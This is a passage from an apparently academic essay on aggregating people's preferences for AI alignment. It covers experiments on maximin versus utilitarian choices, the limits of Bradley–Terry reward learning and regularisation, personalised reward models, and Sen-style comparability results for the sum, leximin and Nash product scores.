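Earlier experiments also found little support for strict maximin. In *Laboratory results on Rawls's distributive justice*, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987) asked groups to agree on a principle for dividing income before members knew their own share. Moore and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people prefer a higher total to a higher minimum, though the groups' favourite principle was to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a floor. In *Focal points and bargaining*, Ken Binmore and colleagues (1993) studied people negotiating for themselves and found it harder to steer them towards the utilitarian solution than towards others. These results suggest that people care about the total but want some protection for whoever gets least. None of the scores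 contains a fixed floor, so the 1987 result does not clearly favour any of them.

These intuitions provide limited justification because participants saw amounts of days, minutes, years and dollars rather than utilities. A utilitarian might also choose to save everyone $51. If each extra dollar matters a little less, so that utility is the square root of the dollars saved, the equal proposal has a total utility of 21.4 and its rival 21.1. If utility is the logarithm of the dollars, adding utilities gives the same ranking as multiplying dollars. The results are therefore compatible with a utilitarian score applied to utilities. Participants were also looking for the best compromise, which need not be the best outcome, so their answers are better evidence of which decisions people would accept than of which score is morally right. Acceptance matters for a system that everyone has to share,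 but these participants were all adults in the United States.

Language models also respond differently to different tasks. In the focused scenarios where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the Nash answer 83 to 93 per cent of the time and never chose the utilitarian one. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign questions to 12 smaller models of varying ability, and counted each assignment as a benefit to the recipient. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the assigning models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards utilitarianism.

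But the allocators were not very good at maximising output either. Their efficiency, measured as correct answers relative to cost, was between 35 and 69, while a simple rule that favoured the best performers reached 122. Some of the models relied heavily on the recipients' initial ratings instead of their results, so part of the inequality may reflect poor judgement of ability. The models also shared the work less equally when they had to keep their reasoning short, and more equally when the prompt included a threat of penalties for inequality.

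### Whether to combine preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy people's combined preferences, whichever formula combines them. One reason is that the preferences people report may differ from what they think is right overall. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment well, but it leaves out the writers' claims. Similarly, if most people who label harmful content do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model that learns from their pooled judgements will probably miss it too.

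Some of their objections would remain even with better data. They argue that maximising the welfare of humanity with a single system would require an impossible amount of computation and give enormous power to whoever built it. They would prefer many systems, each following standards that suit its role and have been negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. Copyright holders might get a veto over the copying of their work. Where actual agreement is impossible, developers could use the standards that people would hypothetically agree to.

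A utilitarian can accept most of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish a standard of rightness, which determines what makes an outcome good, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses. If a central planner would make bad decisions and abuse its power, a utilitarian has good reason to pursue welfare indirectly, through negotiated rules, vetoes and many separate systems. Harsanyi similarly argued that people value freedom from burdensome duties, so a moral code that demanded constant self-sacrifice could lower average utility.

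Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that someone could defend negotiated standards on such grounds, but they prefer to base them on fair agreement because they doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for ranking all consequences. However, fair agreement also requires comparisons between people. To decide whether readers could reasonably reject the authors' veto, someone has to weigh what readers lose against what authors gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such a comparison in an easy case, where one person's wish to avoid severe illness outweighs another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. Negotiators may need only rough judgements like this one, whereas calculating a sum requires a number for each person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against making a score the sole objective of a powerful system than against using one to compare a few candidate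 models that all already respect the agreed standards.

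## What do binary choices reveal about how much a person cares?

Suppose Ana picks response x over response y in 73 out of 100 comparisons, and so does Ben. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each of them separately gives both the same learned reward gap, one unit. Ana may still care twice as much as Ben, because the model's usual form leaves out how reliably people choose. A fuller version multiplies utility differences by a consistency parameter, β, which is higher for people whose choices follow their utilities more closely. The logarithm of the odds of choosing x is then

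$$\log\frac{P(x \text{ over } y)}{P(y \text{ over } x)} = \beta\,(u(x)-u(y))$$

If Ana's utilities for the two responses differ by 2 and her β is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1. If Ben's differ by 1 and his β is 1, it is also 1. Thousands more choices would help us estimate this value more precisely, but not separate consistency from utility. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that when consistency and utility are both unknown, a choice carries information only about their product.

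Choices also do not determine the constant added to every reward, and this constant can differ between prompts because people compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose Ana's learned reward is 4 for an answer about her taxes and 1 for a poem. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to the poetry prompt would put the poem ahead, but the model would predict the same choices. Even for one person, therefore, choices cannot show whether the system served her better on taxes or on poetry. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that developers either impose a normalisation or use the rewards only to compare responses.

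### Why mistakes are informative

If β is the same in all of a person's comparisons, how often they choose each option reveals the relative sizes of their utility gaps. Suppose Ana chooses x over y 73 per cent of the time and y over z 95 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second gap is about three times the first, whatever her β. If she always picked the better response, her choices would reveal only the order. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) finds the same pattern when a moderator learns people's utilities from their responses to recommendations. The utilities can be learned when responses are noisy, but learning becomes impossible again as β grows without limit.

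Knowing only the order in which a person ranks outcomes is a problem when a decision involves risk. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. Someone who never makes mistakes chooses the win over the safe result and the safe result over the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11, and −0.5 if it is worth 9. A system that learned from these choices could not tell which action the person would want it to take.

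The assumption that β stays the same is doubtful even for one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and also one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats both improvements as equally important. Xing describes the opposite case, in which a difference matters a great deal but is hard to notice. If the medical error is subtle, readers may split evenly between the two responses, and the model will treat the error as if it hardly mattered to them.

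When β varies between pairs, the fitted rewards can put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent because B's advantage over C is easy to see. Most people choose the better response in every pair. But if each pair comes up 100 times, B wins 128 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 120, so the fitted model ranks B first.

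Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The votes departed from any single set of scores by more than chance would explain, though not by much. They came from many people and prompts, so varying attention is only one possible cause.

### When a person never wavers

Developers have to put a number on every gap, even those the choices don't determine. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) considers a player who beats another in all five of their games. The estimate that makes this record most probable is a 100 per cent chance of winning, which requires an infinite gap in strength. The same happens if a user picks x over y every time.

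Statisticians call this separation. It can occur without perfect consistency. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* also covers "quasi-complete" separation, where some results go both ways. For example, a user might waver between polite replies but always prefer any of them to a rude one. The gap between polite and rude replies would then be infinite, while the gaps among the polite ones would be finite. Similarly, if a user always picks the shorter response, a reward model that works from features of the text can keep improving its fit by putting more and more weight on brevity.

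The usual remedy is regularisation, which means adding something to the fitting procedure that favours small gaps. One method that Glickman describes gives each side δ fictitious wins against the other. After n real wins out of n, the estimated gap is

$$\log\frac{n+\delta}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.5, five choices out of five give a gap of 2.4. Cutting δ to 0.05 raises the gap to 4.6, and so does keeping δ at 0.5 and collecting 50 choices out of 50. A user who answers more questions can therefore appear to care more. Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely a second win should seem after one win. An analyst who says 75 per cent gets a gap of 1.1 from one choice, while one who says 99 per cent gets 4.6. Either answer may be sensible for predicting the next choice, but the difference between the gaps comes entirely from the analyst's judgement.

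A more common method, the ridge penalty, subtracts a multiple of the squared rewards from the measure of fit. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the rewards follow a normal distribution around zero. Developers who use the same penalty for every user therefore assume that everyone's rewards have the same typical spread. When a user has made many inconsistent choices, the data outweigh this assumption, but when they have made only a few consistent ones, the assumption largely determines the size of their estimated rewards.

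### Units inside personalised reward models

A personalised reward model estimates a separate reward for each user, so developers have to record who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, nobody can learn which responses have the highest average reward across users. Most users supply only a few comparisons, so these models also use structure learned from the whole population, often including a scale for the rewards.

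Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of reward functions that all users share. Each user's own reward is a weighted mixture of these functions, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to one. Suppose there are two shared functions, one for detail and one for brevity, and a longer response scores 4 points higher on the first and 4 points lower on the second. A careful user who wants only detail would pick the longer response 98 per cent of the time. Ana also wants only detail, but she reads carelessly and picks it 73 per cent of the time. To match her choices, the model has to give her a weight of 0.625 on detail and 0.375 on brevity:

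$$0.625\times 4 - 0.375\times 4 = 1$$

It has recorded her carelessness as a preference for brevity. The weights also can't show that one user cares twice as much as another about everything, because each user's weights must add up to one. This matters little for Bose and colleagues' goal of predicting each user's choices from a handful of examples, but it becomes a problem if someone later adds up the rewards across users.

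*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* combines users' rewards with the exponential family described earlier. It represents each user by a list of weights on shared features and sets the same limit on the overall size of each user's weights. If a user's choices fit some set of weights perfectly, fitting keeps increasing those weights until they reach the limit. Two such users end up with weights of equal overall size, even if one of them hardly cares which response they get.

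*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on LoRe but allows negative weights, so that a user can dislike what others want. It includes the consistency parameter in the model but sets it to 1 for everyone, which turns any difference in reliability into a difference in reward. This doesn't affect the final decision, because the method uses each user's reward model only to rank the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings.

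Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found in practice that rewards learned for different users had vastly different scales, which made it harder to train one policy to serve them all. (Their numerical example, rewards of 100 and 50 against 50 and 0, shows a shift rather than a difference in scale, since the gap is 50 both times.) They replaced each reward with the average chance that the user would prefer that option to others in the data. This put everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, and the trained policies performed better in their simulated tasks.

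A chance of winning still combines consistency with utility, so Ana and Ben, who both choose x 73 per cent of the time, would get the same figure. The conversion also hides large differences. Learned gaps of 5 and 10 become chances of 99.3 and 99.995 per cent, which look almost the same even though the second gap is twice as large.

### Separating consistency from utility

A model can let β vary between people, but only with another assumption. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one underlying reward and that people differ only in how reliably they follow it. In their model, reliability depends on known facts about each person, such as age or expertise.

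Even this leaves one ambiguity, because doubling everyone's reliability and halving the reward would predict the same choices. They remove it by fixing part of the reliability formula in advance. For example, if β is 1 plus some multiple of a person's expertise, a person with no expertise has a β of 1, and that person's choices set the unit for the reward. Everyone else's β follows from how consistent they are, compared with that person, on the same reward differences.

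This is reasonable when people are trying to judge the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct, but much less so when they want different things. Their model allows a negative β, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But a user who consistently prefers short answers, in a population that mostly likes long ones, would also get a negative β. If each user had their own reward instead, the user's β and reward would again appear only as a product.

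An experimenter can measure consistency separately when the true gap is known. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of one extra step of difference on the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. If a developer had treated these judgements as preferences and set β to 1 for everyone, one participant would have seemed to care six times as much as another about the angle of a bar. Nobody knows the true gap between two answers about politics, so to use the bar results to correct rewards learned from choices between such answers, developers would have to assume that people who are careless about bars are equally careless about politics.

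In the same experiment, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but its response time carried a little. Response times could therefore help distinguish a close decision from one where somebody missed an important difference. They would not show how much one person cares compared with another, because some people answer faster than others.

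### Asking for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should ask people directly how much better one response is than another. They prove that no algorithm that uses only binary comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose model 1 gives the better response to one prompt and model 2 gives the better response to another. Two developers agree on this, but one thinks the first prompt matters more and the other thinks the second does. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only the comparisons must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

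The proof assumes the comparisons contain no noise. With noisy choices, the Bradley–Terry model could in principle recover the trade-off between prompts if β were the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum reject that assumption because of cases like the spelling mistake and the medical advice. They add that datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so developers cannot observe how often a person would choose each.

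To collect better data, they hired five people to label more than 25,000 pairs of responses by stating the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The payments were hypothetical, and for some pairs the labellers rated the improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. Stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. In one high-value pair (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was only an error code. In a low-value pair (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

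Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary direct preference optimisation, which trains on the choices, with a version that trains on the amounts.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83% | 90% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33% | 92% |
| Favours the labeller's preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
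| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Beats GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence. In that experiment the two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall, and the amounts predicted this better than the choices did. The other rows come from training a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training on amounts made it better on pairs that the labellers considered important and worse on matters of style, as one would expect. But both versions favoured the preferred response barely more often than chance, and with other training settings their accuracy ranged from 34 to 65 per cent, so the size of the gains is uncertain. In another test, which used simulated preferences with a known true reward, the version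 trained on amounts achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward.

### One person's unit and another's

Choices between lotteries can also reveal the relative sizes of a person's utility gaps, without asking for amounts and without relying on mistakes. In the earlier example about car-free streets, Ana's utilities for exemptions, expansion and the present streets could be 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. Suppose she can have the expansion for certain, or a lottery that gives exemptions with probability p and the present streets otherwise. If she is indifferent between them, then

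$$u(\text{expansion}) = p\,u(\text{exemptions}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{present})$$

Indifference at p = 0.9 means the expansion is worth 9 on this scale, and indifference at p = 0.1 means it is worth 1.

A person's preferences between whole AI models can reveal trade-offs across prompts in the same way, because each model provides a lottery over responses to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a complete and consistent set of such preferences determines a person's rewards except for one multiplier shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. That shows whether Ana would give up a better poem for a better answer about her taxes, but not which of the two requests she was better served on, because the constants are still unknown.

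The multiplier is also undetermined, and comparing two people requires it. If Ben's utilities for the three street plans are 100, 90 and 0, he is indifferent at p = 0.9, just as Ana is with 10, 9 and 0. They would also make the same choices about every other lottery over the three plans. Their choices are equally compatible with Ben caring ten times as much as Ana or a tenth as much.

Money also fails to provide a shared unit for comparing how much different people care. If each dollar is worth the same to Ana, an improvement she would pay $5 for is worth five times as much to her as one she would pay $1 for. But Ben may state larger amounts than Ana simply because he is richer. Whitfill and Slocum deal with such differences by dividing each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing.

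That is true for one person's preferences, but not for a total across people who disagree. Suppose Ana would pay $10 to get x instead of y, and Ben would pay $2 to get y instead of x. In dollars, x wins. But if Ana's amounts have a standard deviation of $10 and Ben's have one of $1, dividing each person's amount by their standard deviation gives 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so y wins.

Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy a single preference, the developer's, not to combine different people's interests. For that purpose the labellers are like measuring instruments, and the division corrects for those that read too high or too low. But if Ana and Ben are the people the system serves, dividing by their standard deviations assumes that their preferences are equally strong overall, and no choice that either makes for themselves can test that assumption.

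## Which scores still rank systems the same way when each person's reward is rescaled?

Ana's and Ben's choices cannot determine a common scale for their rewards, but a developer can still look for a score that ranks systems the same way on any scale. *On Weights and Measures* (1977), by the economist Amartya Sen, describes a general method. The analyst first states which changes to people's utilities carry no information. For example, doubling all of Ben's rewards carries none if nothing observable about him would change. The analyst then accepts only scores whose rankings stay the same under those changes. In Sen's terms, information about Ben's scale is then "inadmissible".

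When developers learn a separate reward for each person from binary choices, multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the information they contain.

### Changing one user's numbers

The table shows what happens to the earlier example of P, Q and R when only user 2's rewards change.

| User 2's rewards | P | Q | R | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
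|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1) | (6, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | P | Q | R |
| Multiplied by 4 | (10, 4) | (6, 16) | (4.5, 18) | R | Q | Q |
| Increased by 10 | (10, 11) | (6, 14) | (4.5, 14.5) | P | P | P |

Multiplying user 2's rewards gives user 2 more weight in the sum. P has the highest sum until the multiplier reaches 4/3, Q has it from there to 3, and R has it above 3. Under the minimum, the choice shifts in user 1's favour, because larger numbers make user 2 look better off. R has the highest minimum up to a multiplier of 1.125, then Q up to 6, then P. At a multiplier of 4, a lottery between P and Q would do better than any single response, with a minimum of 8.5. If user 2's numbers are large only because user 2 chooses very consistently, that consistency gives user 2 more influence under the sum and less under the minimum. A multiplier of 4 makes every response's product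 four times as large, so the product ranks the responses in the same order as before.

Adding 10 to user 2's rewards adds 10 to every sum, so the ranking by sum does not change. But user 2's rewards now differ by much smaller proportions, so the products become 110, 84 and 65.25, and P comes first. P also has the highest minimum, because P is user 1's favourite and user 1 now has the lower reward under both Q and R. None of the three scores gives the same ranking after both changes.

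The risk of exaggeration is also a practical reason to want a score that ignores scale. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, study how to share scarce public resources such as fast lanes on a motorway. They point out that if larger numbers bring priority, people have an incentive to exaggerate how urgent their journeys are.

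### What each assumption permits

Assumptions about comparability differ in which changes to people's reward numbers they treat as carrying no information. In the formulas below, a is a positive multiplier, b is a constant, and φ is any increasing function, which preserves the order of numbers but can change the gaps between them. Each of these can differ from person to person only if it has a subscript i.

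| Assumption | Changes that carry no information | What still has meaning | Scores that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | $u_i \to \varphi_i(u_i)$ | Each person's own ranking | None |
| Cardinal non-comparability | $u_i \to a_i u_i + b_i$ | Each person's ranking and the relative sizes of their gaps | None |
| Unit comparability | $u_i \to a u_i + b_i$ | Who gains or loses more | Sum |
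| Level comparability | $u_i \to \varphi(u_i)$ | Who is better off | Minimum, leximin |
| Full comparability | $u_i \to a u_i + b$ | Who is better off and who gains more | Sum, minimum, leximin |
| Common ratio scale | $u_i \to a u_i$ | All of these, and how many times larger one person's utility is than another's | Sum, minimum, leximin, Nash |
| Separate ratio scales | $u_i \to a_i u_i$ | The proportion by which each person's utility changes | Nash |

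The last column covers only the scores discussed so far, and the Nash score also requires every utility to be positive. A rule that ranks systems by one fixed person's reward passes in every row because it doesn't depend on comparisons between people.

Arrow worked with ordinal non-comparability. Cardinal non-comparability fits both von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and rewards learned separately for each person. Unit comparability allows the comparisons of differences described earlier, and level comparability allows the comparisons of levels. A ratio scale adds a fixed zero. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes this zero as an independent norm, such as a welfare level above which adding people to the population might be desirable.

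Scores in the earlier family that fall between the sum and the minimum also need a common ratio scale. But Blackorby and Bossert show that the exponential family's rankings can change if everyone's utility doubles. A developer who uses that family therefore has to know the absolute size of a unit of utility, even if the unit is the same for everyone.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply this method to AI. They define an aligned agent as one whose actions maximise expected social welfare over time, and note that the choice of welfare function depends mostly on what one assumes about people's utilities. Whether an agent counts as aligned therefore depends partly on that assumption. They also require everyone to report utilities between the same two limits, but say that this doesn't make the utilities comparable. They are right, but adding up the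 reports or taking the lowest one treats them as comparable anyway.

The method can show what follows from an assumption about comparability, but not whether the assumption is true. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) repeats a common criticism that work in this tradition assumes comparability without explaining what justifies it.

### Why cardinal utilities do not rescue Arrow's conditions

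Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that use only people's rankings. Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the impossibility remains even if a rule also uses how much more each person values one option than another, as long as utilities can't be compared between people.

The theorem assumes at least three options and four conditions. The rule must rank the options whatever utilities people have. The Pareto condition requires the rule to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. No one person may dictate the ranking. Independence requires that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two options.

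Independence makes the sizes of the gaps useless, because the rule has only two numbers for each person when it compares two options. Blackorby and Bossert show that multiplying and shifting can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For Q and R, multiplying user 1's rewards by 2/3 and subtracting 2 turns 6 and 4.5 into 2 and 1. Doubling user 2's rewards and subtracting 7 turns 4 and 4.5 into 1 and 2. Q is now worth (2, 1) and R is worth (1, 2). User 1's gap was three times as large as user 2's, but the gaps are now equal, which leaves only the fact that user 1 prefers Q and user 2 prefers R.

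The contradiction is easy to see if the rule must also treat the two users alike, a condition called anonymity. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are mirror images, so Q and R must tie. For the same reason, any two responses on which the users disagree must tie. If we add a response S worth (5, 3), user 1 prefers S to R and user 2 prefers R to S, so R and S tie. Since Q ties with R, Q and S must also tie. But both users prefer Q to S, so a tie violates the Pareto condition.

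Arrow and Sen proved the result by requiring that there be no dictator, which is a weaker condition than anonymity. Blackorby and Bossert give a version that also requires that small changes in utility not cause jumps in the ranking. The only rules left are those that follow a single person's utility.

### What singles out the sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that unit comparability leads to the sum. Their other conditions are that the rule can rank options for any possible utilities, independence, anonymity and a strong Pareto condition, under which an option is better if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

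The argument for two people uses an imagined response worth (10, 0), which has the same sum as Q's (6, 4). Unit comparability allows a separate constant for each person, so adding 6 to user 2's reward in both responses doesn't change how they rank. The responses become (10, 6) and (6, 10), which differ only in which user gets which reward, so they tie. P gives user 1 the same reward as the imagined response and user 2 one unit more, so P must rank above Q. The same steps work for any other pair of responses, and applying them to two people at a time extends the result to larger groups.

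Roberts notes that without anonymity, the rule could be any weighted sum. Unit comparability therefore doesn't determine how much weight each person should have, and equal weights need a separate moral argument.

If we know only the order of the differences, we may know that one person would gain more from a change than either of two others would lose, but not whether the gain exceeds both losses combined. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of the differences within the pair of options it is comparing, the only sum that still works gives equal weight to two people and none to anyone else. In practice, other options help to measure the differences. For instance, a third option that differs from the others by the right amount can show whether the two losses together exceed the gain. Even the utilitarian sum therefore relies on information from outside the pair, which was used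 to construct the utilities.

### What singles out the minimum

Roberts and Gevers showed around 1980 that level comparability leads to rules that use only the utility of the person in a particular position, such as the worst-off, the best-off or the middle. The minimum is one of these rules, so choosing it over the others requires some further concern for equality.

P and Q show why these rules are so extreme. Their four rewards are 1, 4, 6 and 10. Only the order has meaning, so we can replace them with 1, 2, 3 and 1000, which makes P (1000, 1) and Q (3, 2). We can also replace them with 1, 500, 501 and 502, which makes P (502, 1) and Q (501, 500). The ranking must be the same both times, though moving from P to Q lowers user 1's reward by 997 in the first case and by only 1 in the second. A rule that ranks Q above P in the second case must also do so in the first.

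d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that leximin, the tie-breaking version of the minimum, is the only rule that satisfies level comparability, independence, anonymity, the strong Pareto condition and two others. One is that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the ranking. The other excludes "leximax", which gives priority to the best-off.

The sum also meets both of those extra conditions, so the difference between the two rules is which comparisons between people they allow. Choosing between them is more than a technical question about measurement, because d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that unit comparability already builds in the utilitarian's lack of concern for how utility is distributed. A rule that must ignore who is worse off cannot give that person priority.

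Allowing comparisons of both levels and differences between people adds surprisingly few rules. With at least three people and the other conditions for leximin, full comparability leaves only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever two sums differ. Roberts explains why the choice is so limited. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Full comparability allows everyone's distance from 10 to be halved or doubled, so (9, 12) and (6, 18) must also be as good as (10, 10). The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot depend on whether everyone is miserable or flourishing, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility must leave the ranking unchanged.

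The Nash score fails here for the same reason. In the earlier example, adding 15 to both users' rewards moved the highest product from Q to P. The score needs a fixed zero, which full comparability doesn't provide.

### How the Nash score avoids the impossibility

d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, when utilities can be any number, a shared zero that can move is no better than having no comparability at all if each person still has a separate unit. Suppose we can add the same constant to everyone's rewards and multiply any one person's rewards by a positive number. If we add 1 to both users' rewards, triple user 2's, subtract 1 from both, and divide user 2's by 3, user 1's rewards are back where they started, but each of user 2's has increased by 2/3. These permitted changes have therefore moved user 2's zero without moving user 1's.

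The Nash score avoids this by measuring gains from a particular outcome. If $u_i(0)$ is person i's utility for that baseline, the gain from option x changes like this when the person's utilities change:

$$u_i(x)-u_i(0) \;\to\; a_i\,(u_i(x)-u_i(0))$$

The constant cancels when the baseline's utility is subtracted, and the multiplier changes the product by the same factor for every option. The ranking therefore stays the same under every change that cardinal non-comparability allows, provided the baseline's utility is changed in the same way.

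This is consistent with Sen's theorem because the ranking of two options now depends on a third, the baseline. With three outcomes, we can compare the gaps between a person's rewards, because the ratio of those gaps is the same on any scale. If user 1 gains 10 over the baseline under P and 6 under Q, rescaling user 1's reward leaves the ratio of 10 to 6 unchanged. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used this idea to characterise the Nash function in 1979, assuming a baseline that is at least as bad for everyone as any other outcome.

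Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a precise version of the weaker independence condition, under which the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's utilities for those two and for at most one reference outcome. When all gains are positive, combining this condition with a Pareto condition, continuity and cardinal non-comparability implies ranking outcomes by a product of people's gains. The gains can have different weights in the product, but adding anonymity makes the weights equal. Elokda and colleagues' claim that the Nash function is the only rule that satisfies independence without comparability holds only for the weaker condition. They also say that no rule works without a benchmark.

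The proof for two people works like the one for the sum, with multiplication in place of addition. To compare Q with R, we can imagine a response with gains of (6, 3.375), which have the same product as R's (4.5, 4.5). Multiplying user 2's gains by 4/3 changes the imagined response's gains to (6, 4.5) and R's to (4.5, 6). These are mirror images, so the imagined response ties with R. Q gives user 2 more than the imagined response does, so Q ranks above R.

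Rescaling one person's reward also leaves the ratio between two Nash scores unchanged. Shilov and colleagues give an example in which two players acting selfishly reach a worse outcome than the best available. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 doesn't change how either should play. But the ratio of the best total payoff to the total they reach rises from 1.5 to 1.625, while the same ratio for Nash scores stays at 2.25.

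The sum also uses other options to set its unit, so using a baseline is a smaller departure from independence than it may appear. But the baseline enters the Nash score directly, so people can argue about whether it is the right one.

### Measuring gains from a reference model

A developer who has learned a reward for each person can apply this by using an existing model as the baseline. Suppose the learned reward for response x to prompt s is $a_i u_i(s,x)+b_i(s)$, where the constant can differ between prompts. Let $U_i$ be a person's average utility over prompts. If the new policy π and the reference policy π₀ answer the same prompts, the constants cancel on each one, and the person's average gain in learned reward is

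$$G_i(\pi)=a_i\,(U_i(\pi)-U_i(\pi_0))$$

We can therefore rank systems by the product of these gains without knowing whether Ana or Ben cares more, or whether Ana was better served on taxes or poetry, neither of which their choices reveal. But each person's multiplier must be the same on every prompt. If Ana chooses more consistently between poems than between tax answers, improvements in poetry will count for too much in her gain, and no baseline can correct that.

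A Nash product can rank systems differently on different scales if the method adds a fixed constant to make everyone's rewards positive, as Zhong and colleagues do. Suppose the fitted rewards are (3, −2) for P, (−1, 1) for Q and (−2.5, 1.5) for R, which have the same gaps as the original table. Adding 10 to each reward gives products of 104, 99 and 86.25, so P comes first. If user 2 had chosen four times as consistently, user 2's fitted rewards would be −8, 4 and 6. After adding 10, the products would be 26, 126 and 120, and Q would come first. The multiplier no longer cancels, because it changes user 2's fitted rewards but not the constant.

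When developers measure gains from a reference model, their choice of that model can change which system has the highest product of gains. Suppose user 1 gets 0 from the reference. P has the highest product if user 2 gets less than −3.5 from it, Q if user 2 gets between −3.5 and 2.5, and R if between 2.5 and 4.5. If user 2 gets −10, for instance, they gain 11 from P, 14 from Q and 14.5 from R. These gains are all large and proportionally similar, so user 1's gains mostly determine which product is highest, and P wins. A user whom the reference model served very badly can therefore have less influence over which system replaces it.

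These large gains are also hard to estimate. If user 2's learned reward for P is 11 units higher than for the reference, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that user 2 will choose the reference over P only about once in 60,000 comparisons. For Q, where the gain is 14, the rate is about once in 1.2 million. Direct comparisons with the reference would almost never distinguish the two gains, so their estimated ratio would depend heavily on regularisation. Adding comparisons with responses of intermediate quality could help by breaking each large gap into smaller ones.

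There may be several reasonable baselines. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025), in its work on traffic, lists the status quo, an outside option, a minimum level of service and a baseline allocation as possible baselines. For an AI system, these might be the previous release, having no chatbot, a set standard of help, and a model before preference training. If a company compares each release with the previous one, an update could reverse its ranking of two candidates even though nobody's preferences have changed.

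A public baseline is still easier to examine than a hidden unit, since anyone can run the old model and ask users what they think of it. But choosing the baseline is a judgement about how to weigh people's interests, which developers overlook when they say that the Nash score requires no such judgement.

### When someone loses from training

The theorem for the Nash score assumes that everybody gains. That assumption is natural in the traffic example, where the baseline is the cost at which a driver would rather stay at home. Drivers who would lose by travelling don't travel, so the calculation leaves them out. Users of a shared AI system may not be able to opt out if the company replaces the old model with one that suits them worse.

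Rescaling a person's reward doesn't change whether their gain is positive or negative, so learned rewards can at least show who has lost. A developer could reject every system that makes someone worse off, but with many users this gives almost anyone a veto over change. The developer could instead replace losses with a small positive number, but using the same number for everyone implicitly treats their rewards as sharing a unit, so rescaling one person's reward can change the ranking.

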